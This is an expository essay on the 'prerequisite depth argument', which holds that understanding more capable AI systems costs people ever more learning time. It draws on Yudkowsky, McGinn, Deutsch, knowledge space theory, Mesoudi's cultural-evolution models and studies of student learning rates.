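# The prerequisite depth argument: do distant machine concepts cost humans ever more to learn?

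## What does the prerequisite depth argument claim?

The prerequisite depth argument is about how long people would need to understand increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some ideas make sense only to someone who has already learned others. If capable AI systems work with ideas that have long sequences of prerequisites, anyone who wants to understand the systems must first learn those prerequisites, and the sequences lengthen as the systems improve. The argument bears on the wider AI safety question of whether people will be able to follow and check what such systems do.

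An air conditioner is a small example of the difficulty. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines people of the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might run cold river water over nearby surfaces, and they would understand why that helps. If someone handed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it a good solution. *Strong uncontainability*, a related reference entry, describes a tenth-century observer who has the exact blueprint. This observer still would not expect the machine to cool anything until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can power a compressor motor.

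That explanation has an order. An air conditioner squeezes a fluid, which makes it hot enough to shed heat to the air outdoors. The machine then lets the fluid expand, which makes it colder than the room, so it absorbs heat from the room. To follow this, the observer must understand that a machine can raise and lower pressure, then that changing the pressure changes the temperature, and also that heat passes from hotter things to colder ones. An intelligent person of the tenth century could learn all of this, perhaps in a few days of patient teaching. The prerequisite depth argument concerns how the teaching time changes when the learner lacks hundreds or thousands of ideas instead of a handful.

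### Concepts and prerequisites

A concept, such as pressure, is a category or abstraction that a person can think with. Someone who has a concept can recognise new cases and work out consequences, not just repeat the word. A commenter in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that in kindergarten they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, but would not have known why they were doing it or been able to work out a forgotten rule again. Black-box use means using a concept or result correctly without knowing what lies behind it. It is often good enough, as it is for driving a car, but the argument is about the effort of learning a concept with understanding.

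A machine concept is a category or abstraction that an AI system uses and for which people have no ready equivalent. The term applies whether or not people could build an equivalent with effort.

A prerequisite is a concept that a learner must already have before they can learn another. *Inferential Distance*, by Alexander, Ruby and colleagues, defines a closely related idea, the number of steps or concepts that two people need to share before one can get a particular point across to the other. Its example is explaining the evidence for evolution. A physicist who had never heard of the theory would still know what evidence is, why scientists prefer simpler explanations and what a naturalistic explanation looks like, so a biologist could go straight to the evidence. With a listener who has no background in science, the biologist would first have to explain what evidence is and why some kinds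 count for more than others. The effort needed to learn a concept therefore depends on what the learner already knows, so any estimate of it applies to a particular learner.

In this argument, prerequisites are only the concepts that a learner cannot do without. Teachers also put many topics early in a course because the order is convenient, and a student could sometimes skip these without harm.

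### The argument in four premises

1. People can learn some concepts only by way of intermediate concepts.
2. More capable AI systems form concepts that lie further from the ones people already have.
3. Each step costs a person some minimum amount of time.
4. A person has only limited time for learning.

Conclusion: the human cost of understanding AI systems rises with the systems' capability.

The first three premises are enough to imply that more distant concepts take ever more time to learn. Suppose, for illustration, that every concept takes at least ten hours to learn. A learner who lacks 100 concepts then needs at least 1,000 hours, and one who lacks 1,000 needs at least 10,000, or about five years of full-time study. Because learning time is limited, beyond some point the target would take longer to learn than any one person has. At 2,000 hours a year, a working life of forty years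 would cover at most 8,000 such concepts and leave no time to use them. Working out how the number of missing concepts grows with the target's depth, meaning the length of the longest chain of prerequisites leading to it, takes a separate calculation.

The argument depends on the minimum in premise 3, so it has to assume that practice and better teaching cannot reduce the time per step towards zero. If every new concept took half as long to learn as the one before it, a chain of any length would take less than twice as long as its first step, and distance would hardly matter.

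In premise 2, "further" could mean stranger to people or more steps away from what they know. A chess engine might sort positions by a feature that nobody has named, but that a strong player could learn from twenty well-chosen examples. That concept would be new to people but only one step from what they know. For learning to take more and more effort, the systems' concepts have to depend on other concepts that people also lack, and those on others again. This is a stronger claim than the common remark that machines think differently from us. Premise 2 also needs evidence the most, since the other three premises are fairly ordinary observations about human learning.

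There are three main replies to the argument. The first appeals to compression, which means replacing a long construction with a short name or statement that people can use in its place. Its defenders deny that a long construction on the machine's side must mean a long path for the human learner, so they reject the inference from a concept's distance to the effort of learning it. The second appeals to the division of cognitive labour, in which different people hold different parts of what a group knows. Its defenders can accept that the whole path is too long for anyone, but they object that premise 4 concerns the limits on one person's time, and a group has far more of it. The third appeals to deference, which means accepting a claim because someone judged competent asserts it, without grasping the grounds oneself. This reply is compatible with every premise. If deference is good enough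 for most purposes, most people will never need to make the effort to understand, however steeply that effort rises. Somebody still has to be competent, though, and the argument applies to that person too.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no canonical statement. Its parts come from several writers, most of whom had other purposes.

The oldest part of the argument is Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), a short essay on why scientists so often fail to get through to a lay audience. Yudkowsky argues that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but did not have to explain what an oasis is. Speakers rarely had to introduce even one new concept, and never several at once. Modern disciplines reach conclusions that may be a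 hundred steps from anything everyone knows, but speakers and listeners still behave as though one step should be enough. A biologist tells a layperson that evolution is the simplest explanation and expects this to settle the matter, forgetting that the listener never absorbed the history of science that gives "simplest explanation" its force. Yudkowsky's remedy is to go back as far as necessary to find something the audience already accepts, then build the explanation from there.

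The prerequisite depth argument takes from Yudkowsky the idea that an explanation is a path whose steps come in order. It does not depend on his evolutionary story, which is speculative and for which he offers no data. His essay is about conversation, and the problem it describes is that people underestimate how long the path is. A speaker who judged the length correctly, and had a patient listener and plenty of time, might succeed. Yudkowsky does not estimate how much effort a step takes, claim that the paths will keep getting longer, or discuss AI.

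Yudkowsky brings AI into the discussion in his 2015 entry. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our own minds. A novice facing a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves, but can be sure that it will not reach out and upset the board. As in the air conditioner case, an agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that we do not and can therefore use strategies that we would not recognise as good even if we saw them beforehand. Yudkowsky is concerned with what people can predict or rule out, and does not discuss how much effort it would take to teach them the missing facts.

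The case for strong uncontainability nevertheless lends some support to premise 2. *Strong uncontainability* argues that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although both belonged to the same species. If so, accumulated knowledge can create a very wide gap between people of equal native ability, and a system that merely learned faster than people do might end up far from them. But the entry also notes that chemists know the rules of their subject well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents, and that a perfect player of tic-tac-toe has nothing to teach a person who knows the basic strategies. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for rich, poorly understood subjects than for small or well-understood ones, and it should not be read as a law covering every subject.

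In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter raises a more recent version of the worry. He asks what becomes of science if AI systems make discoveries that people cannot understand. He expects that such knowledge may be "expressed in concepts that do not map onto our own", since an AI scientist has no intrinsic reason to keep to human categories. He adds that changes in the basic concepts of a science used to take generations, and that AI systems might bring them about in years or months. That would strengthen premise 4, because a learner with a fixed number of hours would be trying to reach a frontier (the most advanced concepts in use in a field) that moves faster than before.

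Carter bases his forecast largely on an analogy with chess and on the history of scientific revolutions. He does not measure how far any machine concept is from a human one, and he does not discuss chains of prerequisites or whether concepts become harder to learn. The prerequisite depth argument combines his worry about unfamiliar concepts with Yudkowsky's description of the path, and adds that each step takes a minimum amount of time and that a human lifetime is limited.

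### Costly concepts and closed ones

This argument differs from the more dramatic claim that some concepts are closed to human beings altogether. *Strong uncontainability* raises that possibility in its closing question: will a superintelligent machine have powers that nobody can explain to us even after we have seen them at work, as with a chimpanzee encountering an air conditioner? A person from the tenth century would be as baffled by the air conditioner as the chimpanzee, but could learn the missing physics, while no amount of teaching is likely to help the chimpanzee.

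The philosopher Colin McGinn's term for the chimpanzee's predicament is cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he says a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn argues that humans are closed to whatever natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and compares us to five-year-olds trying to understand the theory of relativity. The comparison is imperfect because some five-year-olds grow up to be physicists, so their trouble with relativity is partly a lack of time and prerequisites.

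Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, more firmly distinguish closure, which is impossibility in principle, from ignorance due to a lack of time, interest or resources. By that standard, a concept that takes three hundred years to learn is still open to human minds, even though nobody will live that long. Their main criticism of McGinn is that he conflates possessing a true theory of something with having a psychological grasp of that theory. People might manage the first without the second. The distinction also applies to machine concepts, since a research group might be able to write down and test a theory produced by an AI system without any of its members having a feel for why it was true. The prerequisite depth argument concerns the effort needed to grasp a theory, and a group that settled for possessing the theory might need less effort.

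The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite extreme view, holding that people can understand anything that can be explained. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he argues that the brain is a general-purpose computer that can run any program, subject to limits of speed and memory, and that people can extend both with technology. He therefore rejects the idea that some concepts are inherently impossible for us to comprehend.

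The prerequisite depth argument is compatible with this view. Deutsch's claim is about which concepts humans can learn, and he acknowledges that learning them can be laborious. He mentions an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but never will. Nothing in the man's brain prevents it, but he does not want it enough to go through the process of learning. Deutsch also says that someone who thought in the terms of a prehistoric culture would have to learn "a lot more than just the language" to understand quantum computers. In both examples, the learning takes a lot of work, but humans can do it.

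Deutsch can dispute how long the limits in premises 3 and 4 will last, since faster thinking and larger memories would reduce the time per step and extend the time available. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a human brain so easily, and the people who have to understand AI systems now have no such technology. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* goes further, arguing that a finite mind faces a ceiling on the theories it can entertain, which makes the limit "effectively a qualitative limit". That seems right for practical purposes, because a concept that takes more than a lifetime to learn is as unavailable to an individual as one that is closed to human minds. The remedies differ, though, since help with learning is useful only when the obstacle is the time it takes.

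Deutsch does have a separate argument that opposes the conclusion about cost directly. As knowledge grows, Deutsch, in *The Fabric of Reality*, observes, new theories often replace old ones and are easier to learn. Copernicus's account of the planets superseded the more complicated system of Ptolemy, and students can learn it without mastering Ptolemy first. A modern architect understands far more than a medieval master builder did and, according to Deutsch, needs no longer or harder training, because a few general theories have taken over from a mass of rules of thumb. He grants that knowledge also broadens, which makes it harder to take in, but he believes that "depth is winning". (By depth he means how much a theory explains, which has nothing to do with the length of a chain of prerequisites.)

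This is a serious challenge to both premise 2 and the conclusion, since newcomers need not learn a science's discoveries in the order they were made. A machine concept might even give people a quicker way to learn existing material. But Deutsch argues from selected cases and gives no figures for training times. He also concedes that a single modern theory may be harder to understand than any of the old rules of thumb. A few examples cannot settle whether learning becomes easier overall, because that depends on how many concepts the new theory saves people from learning and how much harder each remaining one is to learn.

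### Why the cost matters

Suppose people could in time extend their vocabulary to include the concepts a capable AI system uses. That would help keep such systems understandable, but learning the concepts would take up working time. Finding and naming a machine concept is only part of the job. People still have to learn what the name means and any concepts it depends on, as grandmasters did in a study that taught them concepts from the chess program AlphaZero.

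How much of this understanding people need is a separate matter. Carter points out that patients have taken the diabetes drug metformin for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. He calls it an open question how much people must know to act on what AI systems discover, but he is sure that they must know something. He proposes a "translation layer" between human and machine science, including systems built to explain findings to human researchers. Such systems could help a great deal in finding the shortest path and teaching it well. People would still have to do the learning, and a budget for keeping AI understandable that covers only the software leaves out the time this takes.

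## How does learning cost depend on the pattern of prerequisites?

Learning time depends on how many concepts lie behind an idea, and there can be far more of these than steps leading to it. If two ideas are both ten steps from what someone knows, one might take five weeks to learn and the other ten years, because their prerequisites overlap to different degrees.

### Depth and the missing set

A prerequisite graph has a point for each concept and an arrow from each prerequisite to whatever needs it. The graph has no loops, because a learner would have nowhere to start in a loop of concepts that each needed the next. Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain leading to the target, so a concept that needs nothing new has a depth of one. The missing set contains every concept the learner must still acquire to reach the target, including the target itself.

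The step cost of a concept is the time needed to learn it once the learner has its prerequisites. The total cost is the time needed to learn the whole missing set:

total cost = sum of the step costs of all the concepts in the missing set

If every concept takes the same time to learn, the total learning time is that time multiplied by the number of missing concepts. Depth sets only a minimum for that number, so a concept at depth ten requires learning at least ten concepts but could require many more. For example, a concept that draws directly on 1,000 new, mutually independent concepts has a depth of only two, but at 20 hours per concept it would take 20,020 hours to reach.

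Suppose, for illustration, that every concept takes 20 hours to learn (the real time is a question for psychology), and compare three target concepts at a depth of ten. In a chain, each concept needs only the one before it, so the learner needs 10 concepts and 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time study. In a tree, every concept above the bottom level needs two prerequisites that no other concept needs. The number of concepts doubles with each level down, from one target to 512 at the bottom, for a total of 1,023 concepts and 20,460 hours, or more than ten years of full-time study. In a ladder, each of the nine levels below the target has two concepts, and every concept above the bottom level needs both concepts on the level below it. The learner needs 19 concepts and 380 hours.

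| Pattern | Concepts at depth 10 | Hours at depth 10 | Concepts at depth 20 | Hours at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10 | 200 | 20 | 400 |
| Ladder | 19 | 380 | 39 | 780 |
| Tree | 1,023 | 20,460 | 1,048,575 | 20,971,500 |

A chain of depth *d* has *d* concepts, a ladder has 2*d* − 1 and a tree has 2^*d* − 1. Someone with a working life of 80,000 hours could learn a chain of 4,000 levels or a ladder of 2,000, but would run out of time on the twelfth level of the tree.

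In both the tree and the ladder, every concept above the bottom level has exactly two prerequisites. The only difference is that a learner uses each concept on the ladder for both of the concepts above it, but uses each concept in the tree only once. Because of this reuse, learning cost grows linearly with depth on the ladder rather than exponentially, as it does in the tree.

Some patterns fall between the ladder and the tree. If each level down has one more concept than the level above, a target at depth ten needs 55 concepts and one at depth twenty needs 210, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number to learn. Exponential growth also requires ever more separate starting points. A tree of depth twenty has 524,288 concepts on its bottom level, and a subject with only a few hundred basic ideas would have to start reusing them long before that. This is a reason to expect most subjects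 to be closer to the ladder, although it doesn't establish how wide the ladder is. Researchers can check this in formal mathematics, where they can count the dependencies.

Reuse also makes the second target faster to learn than the first. A learner who has climbed the ladder needs only 20 more hours to learn another concept that rests on the same top pair. The time needed to learn a whole field, divided by the number of useful concepts in it, may therefore be much lower than the time needed to reach any one of them from the beginning.

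The formula leaves out forgetting. Matayoshi, Granziol and colleagues (2018), in *Forgetting curves and testing effect in an adaptive learning and assessment system*, studied how students forget what they have learned from a mathematics program, and how merely seeing a problem in a test seems to help them learn. A learner on a long path would have to spend some time reviewing the lower levels, unless work on the upper levels already kept that knowledge fresh.

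### Prerequisites in school mathematics

The mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the cognitive scientist Jean-Claude Falmagne founded knowledge space theory in 1985. They were dissatisfied with standardised tests, which sort students into a few dozen ordered categories, and wanted an assessment that would identify exactly what a student had mastered. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) explains the theory as it later developed.

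Doignon and Falmagne's unit is a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients. A student's knowledge state is the set of problem types the student has mastered. Many combinations never occur, because some problem types depend on others. They describe a subject by listing the states that can occur, and they impose two conditions on the list. First, a learner must be able to get from any state to any larger state that includes it by mastering one problem type at a time. Second, if a student is ready to learn a problem type, so is anyone who has mastered everything that student has and more.

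A learning path is an order of study in which every stage is a possible state of knowledge. One small example has four problem types, which make 24 possible orders, but only six of these are learning paths. If the time needed to learn each type doesn't depend on the order, all six paths take the same total time, because the student learns the same four types.

A more realistic example has ten problem types from beginning algebra. If these formed a single chain, there would be 11 possible states, counting the one in which the student knows nothing. If none depended on any other, there would be 1,024. Doignon and Falmagne give 34. With 37 problem types they count 4,615 states, compared with 38 for a chain and about 137 billion with no prerequisites. Prerequisites in school algebra therefore rule out nearly all combinations of knowledge, but they leave students considerable choice about what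 to learn next.

The hardest of the ten is an advanced word problem that students solve with a system of linear equations, and it requires all the other nine. On Doignon and Falmagne's list of requirements, the ten fit into five levels. A ladder of that depth would have 9 concepts and a tree would have 31, so the ten are very close to the ladder. They come from a course of about 650 problem types, and the ones left out would probably add levels. But the size of the course also limits how much any problem in it can require students to learn. The course is too small to contain a tree of depth ten, which would have 1,023 concepts.

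Doignon and Falmagne also show that a concept may be reached by more than one route, which a simple prerequisite graph leaves out. In their example, a student who wants to graph a line from its equation must be able to plot points, add integers, handle equivalent fractions and multiply decimals. The student must also have either graphed integer functions or learned both how to multiply binomials and how to simplify quotients with exponents. For a beginner, the missing set has six members by the graphing route and seven by the algebraic one. A student who already has the algebra but has never plotted a point lacks only two by the algebraic route and three by the graphing route. The missing set therefore depends on the route chosen, and the relevant learning cost is the lowest one available to that learner. For a machine concept, the first explanation anyone finds gives only an upper limit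 on the cost of learning it.

The best-known application of the theory is a tutoring program called ALEKS (Assessment and Learning in Knowledge Spaces). More than 25 million students have used it, according to UC Irvine's *ALEKS Has Been Utilized by Over 25 Million Students*. The program estimates a student's state from about 25 to 35 questions, then lets the student choose among the problem types they are ready to learn, meaning those that could each be added to that state on its own.

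Doignon and Falmagne summarise two checks on how well this works. In the first, the program asked each student an extra question and did not use the answer to estimate the student's state. Across 125,786 assessments, the estimated state predicted the answer moderately well, with a correlation of 0.58 on one standard measure and 0.80 on another that tends to give high values. Careless mistakes partly explain why the correlations were not higher. The second check covered 1,940,473 occasions on which students tried to learn something in elementary school mathematics that the program had judged them ready for. The median success rate across problem types was 93 per cent.

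Falmagne and his students founded the company behind ALEKS, so these are not independent results. Still, a success rate of 93 per cent over almost two million attempts is good evidence that children who have the prerequisites can usually manage the next step. It is weaker evidence that they need those prerequisites, because the program offers students only what it estimates they are ready for, and the figure is not compared with the success rate of students who skipped ahead.

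Some of the apparent prerequisites may also reflect how schools teach. Multiplying binomials, for example, is hardly part of the idea of graphing a line. ALEKS's developers build their maps partly from large amounts of student data, and in that data, skills that schools teach early will look like requirements for skills they teach later. *Learning Sequences* (2008), a paper on the mathematics behind ALEKS, discusses adapting the program for other countries and notes that different educational systems would probably produce students with different typical states. Such maps may therefore overstate the missing set for someone who follows a different course.

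### Mesoudi's ceiling on accumulated knowledge

School algebra is fixed, so next year's students can learn the same 650 problem types, but when a body of knowledge grows, each generation has more to learn. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, gives two mathematical models in which people must learn what their predecessors knew before they can add to it. In both models, accumulation eventually stops.

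In the simpler model, a single number stands for how much skill a population has. Each newcomer copies the most skilled member of the previous generation. Copying usually loses something, although now and then a lucky error improves on the original. An earlier model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich treated the average loss as constant, so that a large enough population could go on improving for ever. Mesoudi makes the loss proportional to the amount of skill there is to copy. Skill then rises only until the loss from copying cancels the gain from lucky errors:

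maximum skill = (β / α) × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α is the rate of loss, β is the amount of random variation in copying and *N* is the number of people. The maximum depends on the logarithm of *N*, so extra people help only a little. With Mesoudi's illustrative values, 100 people reach a maximum of about 1.3 and a million people would reach about 3.6, so a population ten thousand times larger has less than three times the skill.

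Mesoudi's more detailed model is closer to the prerequisite depth argument. In it, knowledge consists of separate traits, such as techniques or ideas, and people must learn them in a fixed order. Everyone starts with no traits and has the same total amount of effort to use over a lifetime. They first copy what the previous generation knew, then use any remaining effort to try to discover the next trait. Each attempt at discovery takes more effort than copying a trait. Every trait takes the same effort to copy, however advanced it is, so copying takes up more of a lifetime as knowledge accumulates only because there are more traits to copy.

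Eventually copying uses up almost the whole budget and nobody has enough left to discover anything. Mesoudi derives the largest number of traits that can accumulate:

maximum number of traits = (lifetime budget − cost of one attempt at discovery) / cost of copying one trait

With a budget of 1,000 units, a discovery cost of 10 and a copying cost of 5, the answer is 198. Doubling the budget or halving the copying cost roughly doubles it. Halving the discovery cost raises it only to 199, because by then people spend nearly all their effort on copying.

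The quality of what accumulates is highest when newcomers take the best available trait at each level from anyone who has it. It is lower when they copy everything the most successful person knows, because they also copy that person's mistakes and build on them. A larger population helps up to a point, because somebody is more likely to find the best option at each level. In Mesoudi's simulations, which have 100 options at each level, adding people makes no difference beyond a population of about 100, or about 1,000 when newcomers copy the most successful person. Each person still has to learn the whole sequence in one lifetime. The model contains no specialists, so it cannot be used to estimate what a society would gain by splitting the sequence among its members.

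Mesoudi also lets the costs fall as knowledge grows, to represent printing, the internet and better instruments. Knowledge then rises slowly, takes off and levels out, much as some historians of science have suggested it does in reality. It still reaches a ceiling because Mesoudi does not let either cost drop below one unit. He notes that without this minimum, accumulation would continue to infinity. Premise 3 of the prerequisite depth argument includes the same kind of minimum.

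Mesoudi's assumption that learners retrace the history of discovery is more contentious. The Finch and Pea's *‘May I be excused?’* (2012), a blog post about the paper, sees no reason to accept it and compares it to the discredited saying that embryos retrace their species' evolution. Mesoudi's evidence comes from British mathematics teaching. Pupils learn arithmetic at five to seven, algebra at eleven to fourteen and calculus at sixteen to eighteen, which is the order in which they were invented, and even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. He accepts that other subjects may differ, and that schools skip abandoned methods such as the Babylonian system of counting in sixties.

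The order in which students learn the material matters less than the blog post suggests. A ceiling would still appear if they learned it in a quite different order, provided that each generation had more to learn. The ceiling would disappear if new knowledge replaced old, as when Copernicus's account of the planets spared students from learning Ptolemy's. In Mesoudi's model, new traits only add to what must be learned. The model therefore describes well what happens if knowledge accumulates without simplification, but it doesn't show whether real knowledge accumulates that way.

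Mesoudi also acknowledges that his model is limited to one line of traits, whereas real inventions often combine several. His sequence is a chain, the pattern that requires the fewest traits for any given depth. An individual who can learn 198 traits could complete 198 levels of a chain, 99 levels of a ladder or 7 levels of a tree. Branching would therefore greatly reduce the maximum depth for anyone who had to learn every branch.

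Learning costs do not reduce knowledge in every model. In the simulations of *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, learning costs reduced the number of useful traits in large or well-connected populations. But where selection was most intense and groups interacted, populations with learning costs ended up with more traits than populations without them. Learning costs can apparently affect which traits people keep as well as how many they have time for.

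### Chasing a moving frontier

In Mesoudi's model, the frontier stops moving when people run out of time to learn, because only someone who has reached it can advance it. AI systems that made discoveries on their own would remove that limit, so the frontier could keep advancing even if no human had reached it.

Take a learner who is 100 levels behind the frontier and climbs 50 levels a year. This is the speed of someone who studies for 2,000 hours a year on a ladder with two concepts per level, at 20 hours per concept. If the frontier advances 30 levels a year, the gap shrinks by 20 levels a year and the learner catches up in five years. If it advances 60, the gap grows by 10 levels a year and the learner never catches up. In general:

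years to catch up = initial gap / (learner's speed − frontier's speed)

When the learner is only slightly faster than the frontier, a small change in either speed greatly changes the time needed to catch up. The same learner needs 20 years to catch up with a frontier that advances 45 levels a year, and 100 years if it advances 49.

With three concepts per level instead of two, the learner slows to about 33 levels a year and needs 30 years to catch a frontier that advances 30 levels a year. With four, the learner covers only 25 levels a year and falls further and further behind. If the prerequisites form a tree, each level takes twice as long as the one before, so the learner eventually falls behind any frontier that advances at a steady pace.

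The speed of the frontier does not affect the time needed to learn one fixed concept. If a concept at the frontier today is 100 levels away, a learner who can climb 50 levels a year will reach it in two years, however fast the frontier moves. An auditor who has to understand one finished AI system is in this position, provided that the system stays in use long enough for the understanding to be worth having. For a regulator who has to understand each new system as it appears, the speed of the frontier is decisive. Even after catching up, the same learner would have to spend 60 per cent of their study time keeping level with a frontier that advances 30 levels a year.

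People also retire, and their successors start from the beginning. If schooling leaves every newcomer at the same level, someone who begins ten years later faces a gap of 400 levels instead of 100 and needs 20 years to close it, even though the learner still advances faster than the frontier. Someone who begins 24 years later would need 41 years, longer than a forty-year career.

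## Do people need the intermediate concepts, and what does each one cost?

The calculations so far assume that a learner cannot skip any concept in the missing set and that each one takes 20 hours. Psychologists have evidence on both assumptions, mostly from small laboratory tasks and school subjects. The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well, although more than one set of intermediate concepts can work. It also suggests that each concept takes some minimum time to learn, but that time varies widely, and the studies do not cover concepts at the frontier.

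### Learning the parts first

The records of the tutoring program ALEKS don't show whether students need the prerequisites. A better test gives two groups the same information in different orders. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, did this with an online game about "magic eggs". When an egg with stripes and spots bumps into a stick made of segments, the stick changes length. Participants had to work out that the new length is the old length multiplied by the number of stripes, minus the number of spots. For example, an egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a stick of three segments into one of five.

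Everyone saw six examples, in two batches of three. After each batch they wrote down their best guess at the rule and predicted the result for eight new pairs of eggs and sticks. One group, of 107 people across two experiments, began with three examples that involved only stripes, from which they could learn that stripes multiply the length. Their second batch involved both features. Another 117 people saw the same two batches in reverse. (The second experiment swapped the roles of stripes and spots, and the main results were the same.)

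By the end, both groups had seen the same six examples, which all stayed on the screen. But 37.8 per cent of the people who began with the simple batch stated the full rule, compared with 6 per cent of those who began with the complicated one. The predictions of those who began with the simple batch matched the rule 44.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent for the other group and about 6 per cent for random guessing.

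Finding the part early made a large difference. Of the people who worked out from the first batch that one feature multiplies the length, 79 per cent went on to find the whole rule. In the group that began with the complicated batch, 89 per cent started with a convoluted account, such as one rule for eggs with more stripes than spots and another for eggs with fewer. Half of those people kept their account or made it more elaborate after seeing the simple examples. In *Powering up causal generalization* (2022), an earlier study from the same laboratory, participants identified a compound concept only when the examples came in a helpful order.

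Zhao and colleagues explain these results with a computer model that stores and reuses what it has already worked out. The model starts with a library of seven basic elements (the numbers of stripes, spots and segments, and the integers from 0 to 3) and three operations (addition, subtraction and multiplication). It combines these into candidate rules, checks them against the examples, and adds up to three good ones to the library, along with their parts. It can then use a stored rule as though it were a basic element.

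A rough count shows how much this helps. Seven elements and three operations make 147 formulas with one operation and 6,174 with two, counting each way of writing a formula separately. The full egg rule has two operations, so a learner who starts from nothing has to find it among the 6,174. For a learner who has stored "stripes times length" as an eighth element, the full rule is only one operation away, among 192 candidates. The search for the stored concept and the search for the full rule together cover 339 formulas. Each further operation in the rule would make the search from nothing many times longer.

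The researchers also tried a similar model that could not store new concepts. It tended to find the rule in either order, so it did not reproduce the difference between the two groups. Their own model fitted the results much better, but one of its predictions was only half right. In two further experiments, the examples fitted both a rule that multiplies and then subtracts and a rule that subtracts and then multiplies. When people learned the multiplying part first, 25.4 per cent settled on the rule that multiplies first. When they learned the subtracting part first, only 8.7 per cent did, as the model predicts, but just five of 126 people settled on the other rule. People apparently prefer to add or subtract last, regardless of which part they learned first.

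This is good evidence that people find a complex rule much more easily if they learn its parts first, but not that they must learn the parts first. A few people found the rule after seeing the examples in the unhelpful order, although they could scroll back and may have made a helpful order for themselves. The participants also had to discover the rule, whereas a reader of the description above learned it in seconds, but only because they already knew how to multiply and subtract. A young child could memorise the same description and still not know how long the next stick would be. Telling learners the rule saves them from searching for the right combination of concepts, but they still need to understand those concepts.

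### Working memory and the length of a rule

Working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, has room for about four separate items by a common estimate. A rule with many separate parts should therefore be hard to learn. Jacob Feldman tested this with drawings of amoebas.

In Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), subjects learned which amoebas belonged to an invented species. The amoebas differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei, and a logical rule determined which ones were members. Subjects saw all the members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted the amoebas one at a time. Feldman measured a rule's complexity by counting the features in its shortest formula, including repeats. For example, "large and dark, or large and light" shortens to "large", so its complexity is one.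 "Large and dark, or small and light" can't be shortened, so its complexity is four.

Across 41 types of rule and 215 subjects, accuracy fell as complexity rose. Complexity and whether the members or the non-members were the smaller set together accounted for about half the variation in accuracy. Chater (2000) called the result important in a commentary, *The logic of human learning*, but asked how far it would extend beyond logical rules of this kind. Feldman fixed the study time and counted errors, so his results show which concepts are harder to learn but not how many hours each one takes.

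The hardest of his three-feature rules has a complexity of ten. If each feature is either present or absent, this rule picks out the cases with none or exactly two of the features. Anyone who knows what an even number is can describe it as "an even number of features", which is much easier to keep in mind than a formula with ten terms. The difficulty of a rule therefore depends on how long it is when stated in concepts the learner already has. Through what psychologists call chunking, a familiar concept takes up about one place in working memory, however many ideas lie behind it.

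In practice, people need stored intermediate concepts to learn a concept with hundreds of parts. Someone could write a rule of 500 terms on paper and apply it line by line, but this would only be black-box use. Premise 1 is plausible in this form, which allows any set of intermediate concepts as long as each is small enough to learn from the ones before it.

### The order of discovery and the order of teaching

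Because learners have this choice, they often don't need to follow the discoverers' path. John Napier published his logarithms in 1614, before mathematicians commonly wrote powers with exponents. He defined them using two points moving along lines, one at a constant speed and the other at a speed proportional to the distance it had left to travel. Students today rarely hear about the moving points. They learn powers first, and then learn that the base-ten logarithm of 1,000 is 3 because 10³ = 1,000.

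Napier's moving points helped lead to the discovery of logarithms, but people don't need them to understand logarithms. The modern route requires understanding powers, which in turn requires multiplication. This route skips an awkward construction and reverses the order of two major ideas, but a child who cannot yet multiply still has to learn how.

The same distinction applies to a machine concept. An AI system may form it through millions of training examples in an order that no teacher would choose, but we can infer little from this history about how many prerequisites a person needs. The concept might be quick to teach, but somebody has to find the quick route first, usually someone who already understands the material well. More than a century passed between Napier's book and the general adoption of the definition that students now learn. The first people to learn a machine concept may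 have no such teacher, so they could face a much longer path than later learners.

### How much practice one concept takes

The largest body of evidence on how much effort each step takes to learn comes from educational software. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. The attempts came from 27 datasets covering mathematics, science, languages and computer science, from primary school to university. The unit of learning is a knowledge component, a small skill that a group of exercises tests.

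The typical student answered 65 per cent of exercises correctly at the first attempt and needed about seven practice attempts, with feedback on mistakes, to reach 80 per cent, which the researchers treated as mastery. Students differed greatly in where they started. A student a quarter of the way up the range of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach mastery, while one three-quarters of the way up needed about 4. They differed much less in how fast they improved. A student a quarter of the way up the range of learning rates needed about 8 attempts, while one three-quarters of the way up needed about 7. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali of the company Carnegie Learning, found the same pattern in a sample of more than 15,000 students.

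How similar students' learning rates seem depends partly on how one describes them. According to KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners*, the fastest quarter of students gained about 2.6 percentage points per attempt and the slowest quarter about 1.7. The difference is less than one point, but it means the fast group improved about 50% faster. If that ratio held over a long path, the fast group would learn in about six and a half years what took the slow group ten. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, makes a similar objection to the word "astonishing". He also points out that the learning rates cover only the practice, not what students learned from the instruction before it.

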